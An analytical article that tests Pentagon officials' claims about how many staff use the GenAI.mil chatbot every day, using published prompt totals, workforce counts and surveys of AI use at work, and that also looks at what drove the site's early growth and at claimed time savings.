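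The LinkedIn post that CDO Magazine cited on 22 May gave a total of more than 57 million prompts. Between the launch on 9 December and 20 May there were about 110 working days, leaving out weekends and federal holidays. The average was therefore:

57,000,000 prompts ÷ 110 working days ≈ 518,000 prompts per working day

On these figures, the site averaged no more than about half a million users per working day. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt on each of those days, the total would have been 165 million prompts, nearly three times what the Pentagon reported.

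The weak point in this calculation is the date, because the post was undated. Its count of 1.3 million users suggests that it was already a few weeks old when the magazine picked it up. If so, the site reached 57 million prompts in fewer days, and the daily average was higher. Two other totals help narrow the estimate. Engadget reported 40 million prompts in March, and according to AFCEA, Hegseth gave a total of more than 77 million in June. The table uses mid-month dates for both because the exact days are uncertain.

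| Prompts since launch | Assumed date | Working days since launch | Average prompts per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | mid-March | 63 | 635,000 |
| 57 million | 20 May | 110 | 518,000 |
| 77 million | mid-June | 128 | 602,000 |

The middle row fits badly with the other two. If the site reached 57 million prompts only on 20 May, daily use must have fallen by almost half after mid-March and then more than tripled within four weeks. A steady 600,000 prompts per working day is much more believable, and at that rate the site would have reached 57 million around 28 April. The department was also reporting 1.3 million users around then. The post's figures therefore probably date from late April, and 600,000 is a better ceiling for average daily users than half a million.

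The actual number of daily users must have been well below the ceiling, which assumes that each person sent only one prompt. People rarely use a chatbot that way, since even asking for a summary of a memo and then a shorter version takes two prompts. If the average user sent five in a day, 600,000 prompts would have come from 120,000 people. For another rough comparison, daily users of the Army's CamoGPT in early 2025 were about 5% of the total later reported. The same share of 1.5 million would be 75,000 people, sending an average of eight prompts a day. Neither estimate is a measurement, but both assume ordinary chatbot use and are far below 1.5 million.

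The average number of prompts per user also makes daily use by everyone look implausible. The 1.3 million people counted in the LinkedIn post had sent an average of 44 prompts each, or about two a week over the 20 weeks to late April. Some had joined recently, which lowers the average, but most had been users since the first month.

### Could the check be wrong?

Use seems to have been fairly level from December to June, because by March the site had logged more than half of the prompts that Hegseth reported in June, in about half of the time. This is evidence against a late rise to 1.5 million prompts a day in June, the month Michael was describing, which the average of 600,000 a day since December could not rule out alone. Even if the March total dates from 31 March and Hegseth's from 1 June, the shortest possible gap, the average between them was about 860,000 prompts per working day.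 The totals would not show a sudden jump in the days just before the interview, though none of the published figures suggest one.

Hegseth's prompt total could have been out of date, as his user count was. If so, the site reached 77 million prompts sooner, and the ceiling should be higher. For example, a total from 1 May would mean an average of nearly 790,000 prompts per working day. The CDAO provides a separate limit. On 23 June it described the first six months' use as "tens of millions of prompts", which taken literally means fewer than 100 million, or at most about 750,000 per working day. The office had reused the phrase from the department's release of 1 May, so it may not have checked it closely. But 1.5 million daily users would have produced at least 200 million prompts by 23 June, and an office advertising the site's growth would probably not have called that tens of millions.

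Rounding makes little difference, since an extra million prompts would add about 9,000 to the daily average. Weekend work lowers the ceiling slightly because the calculation assigns every prompt to a working day. The ceiling would also fall if the total included prompts that agents generate during a task. However, the department might count a person who opens the site and types nothing as a user. This could raise the number of daily users above the ceiling, but those people would not be "using AI" in any normal sense.

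The more serious objection is that Michael said "AI" rather than GenAI.mil, while the prompt totals cover only the site. But to bring the daily number up to 1.5 million, other tools would have needed at least 900,000 daily users who were not on GenAI.mil the same day. The published counts are far lower, with CamoGPT and Maven totaling only about 125,000 users. Counting AI features in ordinary office software or search engines, which people may use without noticing, could bring the number to 1.5 million, but it would be odd to include them when answering a question about giving the department a chat interface.

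### Half a million power users in September

Mazol made his estimate on 22 September at a DefenseTalks conference. He said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million of those were "power users", people who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day to do their jobs". He introduced the half-million figure with "I would say" and did not explain how he had arrived at it.

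His definition depends on how often people use the tool rather than how much, so a clerk who asks it one question every morning would qualify but an analyst who spends three long days a month on it would not. Harper described the half million as people "using it heavily", which is a slightly different group.

Half a million is 29% of the people who had ever used the site and a sixth of the department's personnel. It is a third of the number that Michael had said were using AI every day in June. Mazol is a senior official in Michael's own directorate and had good reason to present the site as a success. Daily use is also more likely to have risen than fallen between June and September, since ChatGPT and Grok had just been added to the site. So his estimate is good evidence that Michael's "every day" was wrong.

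Even half a million looks high compared with the prompt totals. In June, users sent about 600,000 prompts per working day. Even if Mazol's power users had sent almost all of them, leaving almost none for the other 1.2 million people, they would have averaged little more than one each. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work nearly every day would normally send more than that. Either use grew a lot over the summer or Mazol's estimate was too high. A prompt total for September would help to settle this, but the department does not appear to have published one.

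Mazol also gave a third date for the Pentagon's starting figure, saying that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. He connected them with "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. That connection makes it more likely that the number comes from the laboratory's September 2024 count for NIPRGPT, and less likely that these were users of commercial tools, which is what Fortune had reported. Mazol's comparison has the same flaw as Michael's, since it sets people who "were using" AI against people who "have used" it.

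### Two million users in one week

In the same week as Mazol's talk, Graham reported a much larger number of users, more than 2 million in a single week. He attributed the figure to a top Pentagon official. This was apparently Stanley, since the article's summary refers to the department's top AI officer.

If the weekly figure means 2 million different people, it contradicts the running total of 1.7 million that Mazol had just given, because everyone who uses the site in a given week also counts toward that total. Mazol's total may have been out of date. The site had gained about 120,000 users a month between February and the end of June, and at that pace it would have passed 2 million by late September. But then practically everyone who had ever logged in would have had to use the site in the same week, including people who had tried it once in December and people on leave. The arrival of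 ChatGPT could have brought in many new users within three weeks, though Mazol did not mention such an increase.

The two officials' numbers are much easier to reconcile if the weekly figure adds up daily counts. Someone who logged in on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday would count three times. Half a million power users who each used the site on four days would produce a total of 2 million, with no new users. The figure could also be inflated if the department counts Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok users separately and adds the counts together. Both explanations are guesses, but they assume less than the alternative, which is that nearly all past users returned in the same week.

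Even if 2 million different people used the site in a week, that would not show that 1.5 million used it every day, because many might have logged in only once. The department does not appear to have published a monthly count of active users, or any count since September.

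## Is a user share of under half high or low?

The Pentagon's share of AI users is about average for an American workplace. The 1.5 million users Michael cites are 43% or 50% of the workforce, depending on which of his two workforce totals is used. In surveys, 43% of public-sector workers and about half of all workers report using AI at least a few times a year. The department reached that level quickly, though it was helped by a free tool and an order from its leadership.

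### 3 million or 3.5 million?

Michael did not break down the workforce figures he used, 3 million in May and 3.5 million in June. Even the 50% share was generous, because the Department of War's (2026) article on the May panel also put the workforce at "more than 3 million".

Official figures allow a rough reconstruction. The best count of civilians is in *Civilian Workforce* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The only figure for contractors is an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. The military figures in the table are rounded.

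| Group | Size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty military | about 1.3 million | full-time troops, without the Coast Guard |
| Selected Reserve | about 760,000 | reservists and National Guard members who train regularly |
| Civilian employees | 714,780 | staff on 1 January 2026 |
| Contractors | about 400,620 | full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2024, for some services only |

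These add up to about 3.2 million, or 2.8 million without the contractors. Michael's 3 million could be either total, rounded. His 3.5 million would require more than 700,000 contractors, which is possible because the official estimate is incomplete. It covers only four categories of services, leaves out some agencies whose contractor numbers may be secret, and converts hours into full-time jobs, so two people working half-time count as one. GAO's civilian figure also leaves out employees paid from the earnings of base shops and clubs.

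Contractors belong in the total because they can log in to GenAI.mil and so are among its users. Leaving them out would raise the share to 54%, and including the official estimate would make it 47%.

The civilian workforce is also shrinking. GAO counted 78,375 fewer civilians in January 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 9.9%. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a lower GAO total for the same month, 695,248 civilians. GAO attributes such gaps to differences in method, for example whether a count includes employees in nonpay status. Neither the decline nor the gap changes the share of AI users much. Adding the 78,375 civilians back would lower Michael's 43% by about one percentage point.

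A running total of users still includes people who tried the site and then left the department, while the workforce total does not. The civilian workforce shrank by almost 13,000 in December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened, and troops leave continually. The share of current staff who have used the site is therefore somewhat lower than the running total divided by the workforce.

Officials' choice of user count can affect the share as much as their choice of workforce. In written statements for the same hearing on 14 May, Stanley said GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and Michael said it had over 1.4 million. Out of 3.5 million people, those counts are 34% and 40%. Stanley's number was probably out of date, because other officials had been using it since March.

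### Who has a desk?

Nearly everyone in the table can get the identity card that GenAI.mil requires. The Department of War issues it to active-duty troops, the Selected Reserve, civilian employees and eligible contractors, according to its *ID Card Issuance and Replacement* (2021). But users also need a computer on the department's network, and many jobs don't come with one.

Most members of the Selected Reserve train about one weekend a month and two weeks a year. They can try the site during training, but they can hardly use it daily for military work. On active duty, a company commander writes evaluations, award citations and training plans, while a young rifleman or a flight-line mechanic writes very little.

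Not all civilian employees are office workers either. GAO says their work includes caring for patients and maintaining weapons and buildings, as well as accounting and logistics. In September 2025, 43,441 civilians worked in military hospitals and clinics, 13,893 for the department's school system and 10,452 for the agency that runs its grocery stores. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, where a chatbot that reads documents has more obvious uses, had 10,345.

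The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of staff who work at a computer, but an older Army figure allows a rough estimate. When the Army switched to new office software several years ago, the change affected 1.4 million users, but the Army moved only 895,000 email accounts, according to its *Cohesive teams drive NETCOM’s continuous improvement, Army 365 migration*. If that ratio of 64% held across the department, about 2.2 million people would have a work mailbox, and 1.5 million users would be about two-thirds of them. The estimate is weak because some of the other Army users may have received new accounts instead of moving old ones. Still, the share among people who could easily use the site must be higher than 43%.

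### Why a share of firms is the wrong comparison

Rogelberg compared the Pentagon's 43% with 19.5% for American companies, a figure from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The 19.5% is the share of businesses that reported using AI in the previous two weeks, not the share of employees who used it, so the comparison does not show that the department is more than twice as advanced as private business.

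If a town has nine shops of five workers each and one factory of 955, and only ten clerks at the factory use AI, then 10% of firms use AI, 95.5% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it, and 1% of workers use it themselves. Only the last figure can be compared with Michael's 43%. In a survey of employers, the Pentagon would be a single employer answering "yes", and it could have given that answer years before GenAI.mil opened.

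Small firms pull the Census figure down. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 are 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all firms were using AI in early May, compared with 37% of those with at least 250 employees. Rogelberg included a similar figure for large firms, 36.1%, but that is still a share of firms.

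Counting each firm in proportion to its staff raised the Census figure for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. A separate survey of executives that Allen cites found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

The wording of the question also affects the reported rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that this change alone raised the rate. The New York Fed (2026) found far higher rates in its August regional surveys, with 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers using AI, even though it excluded firms that used AI only to search for information. The Pentagon's 43% would appear low compared with those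 figures.

### How the Pentagon compares with other workers

Surveys of individual workers are a better comparison, and several distinguish occasional from daily use. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). By August, those shares had risen to 53%, 32% and 16% (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

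Government workers' use of AI is close to the national average. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reported that 43% of them used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, compared with 41% of private-sector workers. Frequent use was more common in the private sector, where 25% used AI at least several times a week, compared with 21% in government.

The table compares these results with the Pentagon's. The lower figure in each Pentagon range is based on a workforce of 3.5 million, and the higher figure on 3 million. The daily share is based on Mazol's estimate of half a million "power users".

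| Group | Any use | Weekly or more often | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers, November 2025, generative AI (Allen) | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Public-sector workers, late 2025 (Makridis) | 43% | 21% | not given |
| US workers, February 2026 (Kemp) | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| US workers, August 2026 (Gallup) | 53% | 32% | 16% |
| Pentagon, June 2026 | 43–50% | not published | not published |
| Pentagon, September 2026 | 49–57% | unclear | 14–17% |

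The weekly column mixes two definitions. Allen's source counts anyone who used generative AI at least once in the previous week, while Gallup counts only people who use AI at least a few times a week.

The Pentagon's "any use" figure isn't quite comparable to the surveys either. It includes someone who opened GenAI.mil once in December and never returned, who would not meet Gallup's standard of a few times a year. But it probably covers only one website, while Gallup's respondents can count any AI tool they use at work. The first difference raises the Pentagon's figure relative to Gallup's and the second lowers it, but nobody has published the data needed to measure them. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon is somewhere near the average.

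The daily figures also look ordinary. Mazol's half a million daily users are 14% to 17% of the workforce, and Gallup's figure for all employees a month earlier was 16%. If Michael's "every day" had been literally true in June, the Pentagon's daily rate would have been 43%, about three times the national rate. That would nearly match the 44% Gallup found in August in the technology industry, which was well ahead of finance, the next highest industry, at 29%. An employer with hundreds of thousands of infantry, mechanics and part-time reservists is unlikely to use chatbots as heavily as software companies do.

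The claim of more than 2 million users in one September week, if it counts different people, would amount to at least 57% of the department. That is just as far above the national rate. Nearly four in ten employed adults nationwide had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Poleg (2026), who charts survey data from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

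A tougher comparison is with public bodies that have already adopted AI. Makridis found that 78% of their employees used it at least occasionally where managers gave little support, and 88% where managers gave a lot. Frequent use ranged from 37% to 65%. The Pentagon has openly adopted AI, so its 43% to 50% is low by this standard. However, the survey's percentages are probably inflated, because Gallup relies on employees to know whether their organization has adopted AI, and people who use a tool are more likely to know that it exists. The Pentagon's total includes people who have never heard of GenAI.mil.

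### Other federal agencies

No comparable user count exists for the rest of the federal government. Rogelberg cited Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) as evidence of slower adoption elsewhere, but Brookings counted AI projects, which agencies call "use cases", not users. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 projects, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for over half. The 11 small agencies that took part reported 60, or 2% of the total.

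The inventory of agencies' AI use cases can count a chatbot open to 100,000 employees and a pilot with six users as one use case each. Agencies also disagree about what to report, and some listed ordinary statistical programming languages. The Pentagon is not in the inventory because the Department of Defense is exempt from reporting.

Brookings' interviews and documents suggest that several things slow agencies down: a shortage of technical staff, a culture that avoids risk, slow purchasing and budgeting, and public distrust of AI. Nearly 60% of the projects with a known status were still pilots or had not been deployed. Making one product available to a whole department within days was therefore unusual, whatever share of the staff went on to use it.

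### Fast for its size, or modest for a free tool?

The growth looks fast compared with that at other employers. In Gallup's surveys, the share of public-sector workers who used AI rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% in late 2025. At the Pentagon, 700,000 people, or 20% of a workforce of 3.5 million, had tried NIPRGPT by December 2025. Six months later, GenAI.mil alone had reached 43% of the workforce. Few employers have millions of staff, and the Pentagon's are spread across bases and ships around the world.

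Part of that speed came from starting late. Many staff already used chatbots at home, and Michael told the Hudson Institute audience that the department was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world". An organization can reach an average level of use more easily when the product is mature and people already know how it works. The 20% starting point is also too low, since it leaves out people who had used only the Army's tools.

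The share can be seen as low because little stood in the way of using GenAI.mil. It was free to users, it appeared on their work computers, and their most senior boss told them to use it. Yet after more than nine months, the official total of 1.7 million users implied that between 43% and 51% of the workforce had never logged in. A company that gave all its office staff a tool on those terms would probably be disappointed by that result.

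But not everyone at the Pentagon works in an office, which considerably weakens the case that the share of users is modest. If only about 2.2 million people have a work mailbox, as the old Army ratio suggests, 1.7 million users would be more than three-quarters of them. That is close to the 78% Gallup found in public bodies that had adopted AI but whose managers did little to encourage it.

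## Why did use grow so quickly?

GenAI.mil grew fastest in its first month, when about a million people tried it. Most of the possible causes of that early growth date from 9 December 2025, when the Pentagon gave staff access to the site, advertised it on their screens and told them all to use it. The AI strategy, the armed services' adoption orders, most of the training and the GenAI.mil Task Force came later, so they can explain only the slower growth after the first month. The published figures do not show how many of the first million people wanted to use the site and how many were following an order.

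### Michael's explanation

According to Michael, the demand already existed. The day before the launch, he told DefenseScoop that staff would begin learning to use AI as soon as they had it. At the Hudson Institute in June, he said staff were already using chatbots in their private lives and knew what they could do, but "it just wasn't available at work". The department gave staff a chatbot and dealt with the unclear rules. It then collected examples of how people used it, such as writing a job description, and shared them so that others would try the same.

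Much of this is plausible. Some troops interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published about a week after the launch, had previously used only public chatbots. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* reports that Captain Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said his service had never had a generative AI tool for all its people. Marines could use the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. But "not available at work" is too strong, because some 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT.

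Clearer rules may have brought in cautious people later, but they can't have caused the early rush. Half a million people had logged in within a week. In mid-December, DefenseScoop's sources said the department had issued no comprehensive guide to the site and had offered no formal training, and that the main rule they had received was a ban on uploading personal data. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the site until someone gave him "a very specific left and right", meaning clear limits. On the first day, staff did have a single official address and permission to enter controlled unclassified information.

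### The pop-up and Hegseth's order

On 9 December, people logging in to their government computers saw a pop-up with a GenAI.mil logo, a quotation about victory and innovation, a link, and the line "I want YOU to use AI". Posters around the Pentagon carried the same slogan under a picture of Hegseth pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office had wondered whether an adversary had hacked their computers. Their suspicion was reasonable, because many cyberattacks begin with an unexpected message urging people to click an unfamiliar link.

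The department launched the site quickly, 54 days after the order, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS. That would date the order to mid-October. Several officials told DefenseScoop they had known for months that the site was coming but had not expected it to arrive this way. The haste may help explain why staff saw the advertising before any proper guidance.

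At the launch, Hegseth sent a memorandum and email telling all staff to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", as Lopez and Arroyo both reported. He wanted AI in their "battle rhythm", the regular cycle of a unit's work, "every single day". The full text, the Department of War's *Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI* (2025), is less than a page long. It includes no minimum amount of use, no way of checking use and no threat of a penalty.

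Later accounts disagree about how firm the instruction was. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a Pentagon article about the additions of 31 August, Lopez described the email as "inviting them to try" the tool. In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, Collins (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had "mandated the use" of the site. Collins's wording is closer to Hegseth's, since few people in uniform would read "I expect every member" from the secretary of war as an invitation.

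A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil also felt unlike earlier tools because it came with a department-wide mandate, while the others had seemed optional. But the Air Force leader who was waiting for clear limits said, "I don't feel forced to use it." By September, roughly half the workforce had never logged in, so commanders cannot have enforced the mandate strictly.

### First reactions

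The people DefenseScoop interviewed were divided about the tool. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, which earned him "a lot of kudos", and said it covered points he had not considered. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had given its people, if not the best. A reservist found the 60-day training plans it wrote acceptable, though they lacked military terms and contained some "AI slop", or generic filler.

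Others were angry. The Air Force leader said the site had "literally been shoved into our face", and he and other troops he knew doubted it worked well. A defense official said people were "furious" because the site could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to close. Several people wanted to know who could read their prompts and whether the companies would train models on them.

The corporal thought younger troops were readier to use the site than their leaders, whom he compared to teachers who forbid Wikipedia. If he was right, some of the demand came from junior personnel, as Michael's account implies. But only a few people were interviewed, most of them anonymously, so the interviews show a range of opinion but not how common each view was. That would take a survey of staff about GenAI.mil, and nobody appears to have published one.

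### The January strategy

The table sets the main measures beside the approximate number of people who had used the site by then.

| Date | Measure | People who had used the site |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | access, pop-up, Hegseth's memorandum and email | none |
| 31 December | closure of NIPRGPT | between 500,000 and 1 million |
| 9 January 2026 | AI strategy signed | about 1 million |
| 21–28 January | Marine Corps and Navy orders | 1 million to 1.1 million |
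| 30 April | Navy's deadline for moving to the site | about 1.3 million |
| 20 May | Task Force announced | 1.4 million to 1.5 million |

Hegseth signed the strategy a month after the launch, and the department released it three days later. The strategy listed seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one leader, a tight schedule and monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary and Michael (Department of War, 2026). The sixth was GenAI.mil, whose stated aim was to give three million people access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". In January they had only the unclassified site.

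The strategy doesn't explain sign-ups that came before it, but it gave officials strong reasons to keep the numbers rising. Hegseth called adoption rates "decisive variables" and told the CDAO to measure both how much people used AI systems and what the systems did for the mission. The department would use mainly those measures to decide which systems to fund and which to drop. At the press event where he introduced Stanley, he gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of deployment speed, according to Air University.

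Tying money to use can distort the figures. Suppose a program manager has two tools, one that saves a few hundred engineers a day of work each week and another that 100,000 people open once out of curiosity. If the manager's budget depends on the number of users, the second tool looks better. Measuring mission impact should help prevent this, but the department has published user counts for GenAI.mil and no comparable figures for impact.

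Hegseth also tried to cut the delays that had held earlier tools back. He ordered new models onto military systems within 30 days of their public release and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law. Google met the 30-day target with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reached the Pentagon and the public on the same day, 19 May, according to CNAS. A current model gives people a reason to come back, though it's hard to tell how many would have stayed away without it.

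### Adoption by the services

The services began making GenAI.mil their standard tool within two weeks of the strategy. The Marine Corps went first, on 21 January. It said it would move "duplicative, general-purpose" use of generative AI onto the site, and it required commands to get headquarters' approval for any separate tool. Marines could still use CamoGPT and other approved systems. Late that month, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the Air Force and Space Force were adopting the site and phasing out older systems, Perez reported for MeriTalk.

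The Navy had the strictest policy. According to Edwards, its memorandum of 28 January made GenAI.mil the "mandated" platform for all users in the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, and gave every organization until 30 April to switch to it. Commands had 15 days to report every generative AI tool they had or planned, so that the department could begin merging them.

Hegseth told each person to use AI, whereas the Navy told its organizations which AI to use. A supply office that already drafted its memos with another chatbot had to switch, but an office that used no AI could apparently comply without anyone logging in. The Navy's order would therefore move existing AI users to GenAI.mil more reliably than it would create new ones.

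The Army opened GenAI.mil to all its people but kept CamoGPT and its other tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). By early February, every military branch except the Coast Guard had made GenAI.mil its main platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*.

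The orders may have helped in the spring. The running total rose by between 100,000 and 200,000 in the eleven weeks from 2 February to 23 April, and by between 300,000 and 400,000 in the nearly nine weeks after that. The faster growth began around the time of the Navy's deadline. But the department was also promoting its new tools for building agents, and officials sometimes repeated old totals, which could make growth look sudden when they updated them. A count of users by service would show whether sailors and Marines made up most of the new users, but the department does not appear to have released one.

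### Closing the older tools

The Air Force closed its NIPRGPT chatbot on 31 December 2025, months earlier than planned. That month it told users to move their work and data to GenAI.mil or another approved system, according to DefenseScoop. The closure gave people who relied on NIPRGPT a stronger reason to switch than publicity alone would have.

NIPRGPT's closure could account for at most 700,000 of GenAI.mil's first million users, and only if everyone who had ever tried NIPRGPT moved within a month. The real number must have been much lower, because many of those people would have tried it once and stopped, or left the department. Also, half a million people had tried GenAI.mil by mid-December, while NIPRGPT was still running. Some had probably heard that NIPRGPT was closing, but they did not have to switch yet.

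Older tools have continued to disappear. The CDAO (2026) moved GAMECHANGER, which staff use to search policy documents, to GenAI.mil on 26 June. The move came two weeks after Michael's Hudson interview, so it did not contribute to the 1.5 million users.

### Training and the Task Force

The CNAS essay recommends that other organizations copy GenAI.mil's widely available training, single shared site, and encouragement from the top, including the posters. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, is director of defense strategy at Google's government business. He knows the project well, but his employer also benefits if others copy it.

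There is little evidence that training caused the growth. Stanley told Congress in May that the department had trained more than 30,000 of the site's more than 1.2 million users, or about 2.5%. Michael said at the Hudson Institute that 50,000 people had taken an hour-long session with Google and that others were on a waiting list. Those 50,000 are about 3% of 1.5 million users. Online self-help material was available from the start, and nobody has said how many people read it. But the waiting list suggests that most people began using the site first and looked for training afterwards.

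The Navy added incentives in early spring. Its leaders pointed staff to free courses and asked them to record the time AI saved them, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*. They also announced a challenge to "recognize individuals who achieve the greatest measurable time savings". The challenge could encourage people to find real uses for the tool, but it also gives them a reason to overstate the time they save.

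The GenAI.mil Task Force began too late to explain Michael's figure of about 1.5 million AI users in the department. The CDAO announced the task force on 20 May, the same day Michael gave the figure in Tampa. According to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026), it is a 180-day pilot led by two captains, Anthony McHugh of the Air Force and Ryan Hetrick of the Army. Its technical experts work inside operational units and help them build AI into their daily tasks. By July they were working with the 82nd Airborne Division and its parent formation, the XVIII Airborne Corps.

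Placing experts in units follows the example of Project Maven, which Stanley says succeeded partly because engineers sat with troops and studied how they worked. This approach adds users much more slowly than a pop-up does. The CDAO's decision to try it suggests that the office thought access alone was not enough, at least for combat units.

### Willing use or compliance?

NIPRGPT's growth gives a rough idea of how quickly staff start using a chatbot without an order from the secretary. It attracted 80,000 users in its first three months, which Air & Space Forces Magazine called swift, and 700,000 in a year and a half. Many staff were therefore willing to try a chatbot before Hegseth told them to, but GenAI.mil grew many times faster, reaching 500,000 users in a week.

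The order can't account for all of the difference. NIPRGPT was an experiment, and the Army blocked it on its networks in April 2025. Chatbots had also improved and become more familiar by the time GenAI.mil opened, and a pop-up for the site appeared on screens across the department. The Pentagon could have compared two groups by opening the site at every base while sending Hegseth's message to only half of them at first, but it introduced everything to everyone at once.

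The Coast Guard is the closest thing to a comparison group. Its personnel can reach GenAI.mil on their government devices, according to DefenseScoop, but Hegseth's order did not apply to them because they belong to the Department of Homeland Security. If a similar share of them signed up in the first month, that would suggest the order mattered little, but nobody appears to have published the figure. The comparison would also be imperfect because the Coast Guard has its own chatbot.

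The running total of users counts anyone who logged in even once to satisfy a commander, so it doesn't show how many people wanted to use GenAI.mil. The prompt totals are slightly better evidence of willing use. By late April users had sent an average of about 44 prompts each, far more than anyone needed to satisfy an order. But the average could be that high even if many people had barely used it. If 300,000 people had sent 180 prompts each and another million had sent three each, the total would be the same 57 million.

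Repeat use is better evidence that people wanted to use the site, but it isn't proof, because Hegseth asked for daily use too. If Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users is right, a large minority of those who tried the site made it a habit. Most of them probably found it useful, because there is no sign that anyone checked who stayed away or punished them. The other 1.2 million may include both occasional users with a real need and people who logged in once in December because Hegseth had told them to.

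## What do people use it for, and does it save time?

Staff use GenAI.mil mainly to draft, summarize and search documents. The site very likely saves time on some of that work, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much. The savings officials quote come from hypothetical examples, anecdotes and people's estimates of the time they saved in their own work.

### Drafting, summarizing and searching

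At the Hudson Institute in June, Michael gave writing a job description as an example of a simple use. Google's examples are similar. Kelly (2026) reported in *Gemini for Government* that teams were using the tool to write first drafts of white papers and acquisition frameworks, which set out how an office plans to buy something. Others used it to summarize long documents and prepare briefings for leaders. Kelly is Google's vice president for federal customers and probably chose uses that show the product at its best.

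Performance reports, award packages and briefing slides take up much of the military's office time. In the sponsored AFCEA article, Jonathan Hudgins, a Google manager and Air Force reserve officer, estimated that such paperwork takes two to three hours of a working day. He said generative AI was "chipping away" at those hours but did not say how many it had removed.

Many users seem to work from their own files. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents, or about one for every eight prompts, according to the LinkedIn post that CDO Magazine reported in May.

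Contracting is one of the better-documented uses. The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, has used three agents across the brigade since 8 April, according to DVIDS. One helps write market research reports, which survey what suppliers can offer. Another drafts performance work statements, which describe the results a contractor must deliver, and a third reviews them. The brigade says the agents make this work faster and improve its quality.

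Staff can also use the site to look up policy with GAMECHANGER, a search engine that the CDAO moved there in June. It holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents. Stanley said more employees would find the tool on GenAI.mil because all of them can use the site. On 23 June the CDAO announced that users could search policy there from 26 June, the day it would retire the old application. In a revised notice on 26 June, the CDAO described the new version as a beta (an unfinished test version) and expected the full one later in the summer, so staff lost the old tool before its replacement was complete.

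The CDAO also says GAMECHANGER often cuts research "from months down to hours". The office did not identify any research that had taken months, though a search engine can find a rule faster than a person reading thousands of documents. The claim is about GAMECHANGER in general, so it is not evidence that the move to GenAI.mil saved any time.

### A yearly report to Congress, step by step

The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cited. Michael was talking about an annual report of this kind, drafted from papers loaded into the tool, when he claimed that AI could cut "200 hours of staffing time" to five.

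To write a yearly report to Congress on repairs to family housing at military bases, an officer would start by collecting the law that requires the report, last year's edition and this year's repair figures from each base. GenAI.mil would be of little help with this. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tested the site in the spring and wrote in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* that its agents could not reach email or shared folders.

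The officer then uploads the papers and asks for an outline that covers every question in the law. The model drafts each section from those papers. The officer might ask for a shorter summary or a comparison with last year. Schaeffer found that the model stopped partway through large jobs until the user told it to continue. It also often failed to format tables and could not produce a spreadsheet, so the officer might have to build the table of repair costs by hand.

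Next, the officer checks the draft against the papers, because the model can get a figure wrong. Lawyers and budget staff comment on it, the officer settles any disagreements, and a senior official signs it. A chatbot could help answer the comments, but it can't approve the report on the department's behalf or supply figures that a base hasn't sent.

### From 200 hours to five

If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each and AI cut that to five, the total saving would be:

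1,400 reports × 195 hours = 273,000 hours

A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so this equals the work of about 131 people, or about one in every 23,000 at the Pentagon. That would help the offices concerned, but saving time on congressional reports could not transform the department's productivity, even if Michael's numbers were right for every report.

The 273,000 hours are based on an example Michael gave as an illustration, so they are not evidence of a real saving. He did not name a report or say that anyone had timed one. The count of 1,400 is also six years old, and reports vary widely in length and difficulty. Some contain classified material, which staff cannot put on the unclassified site.

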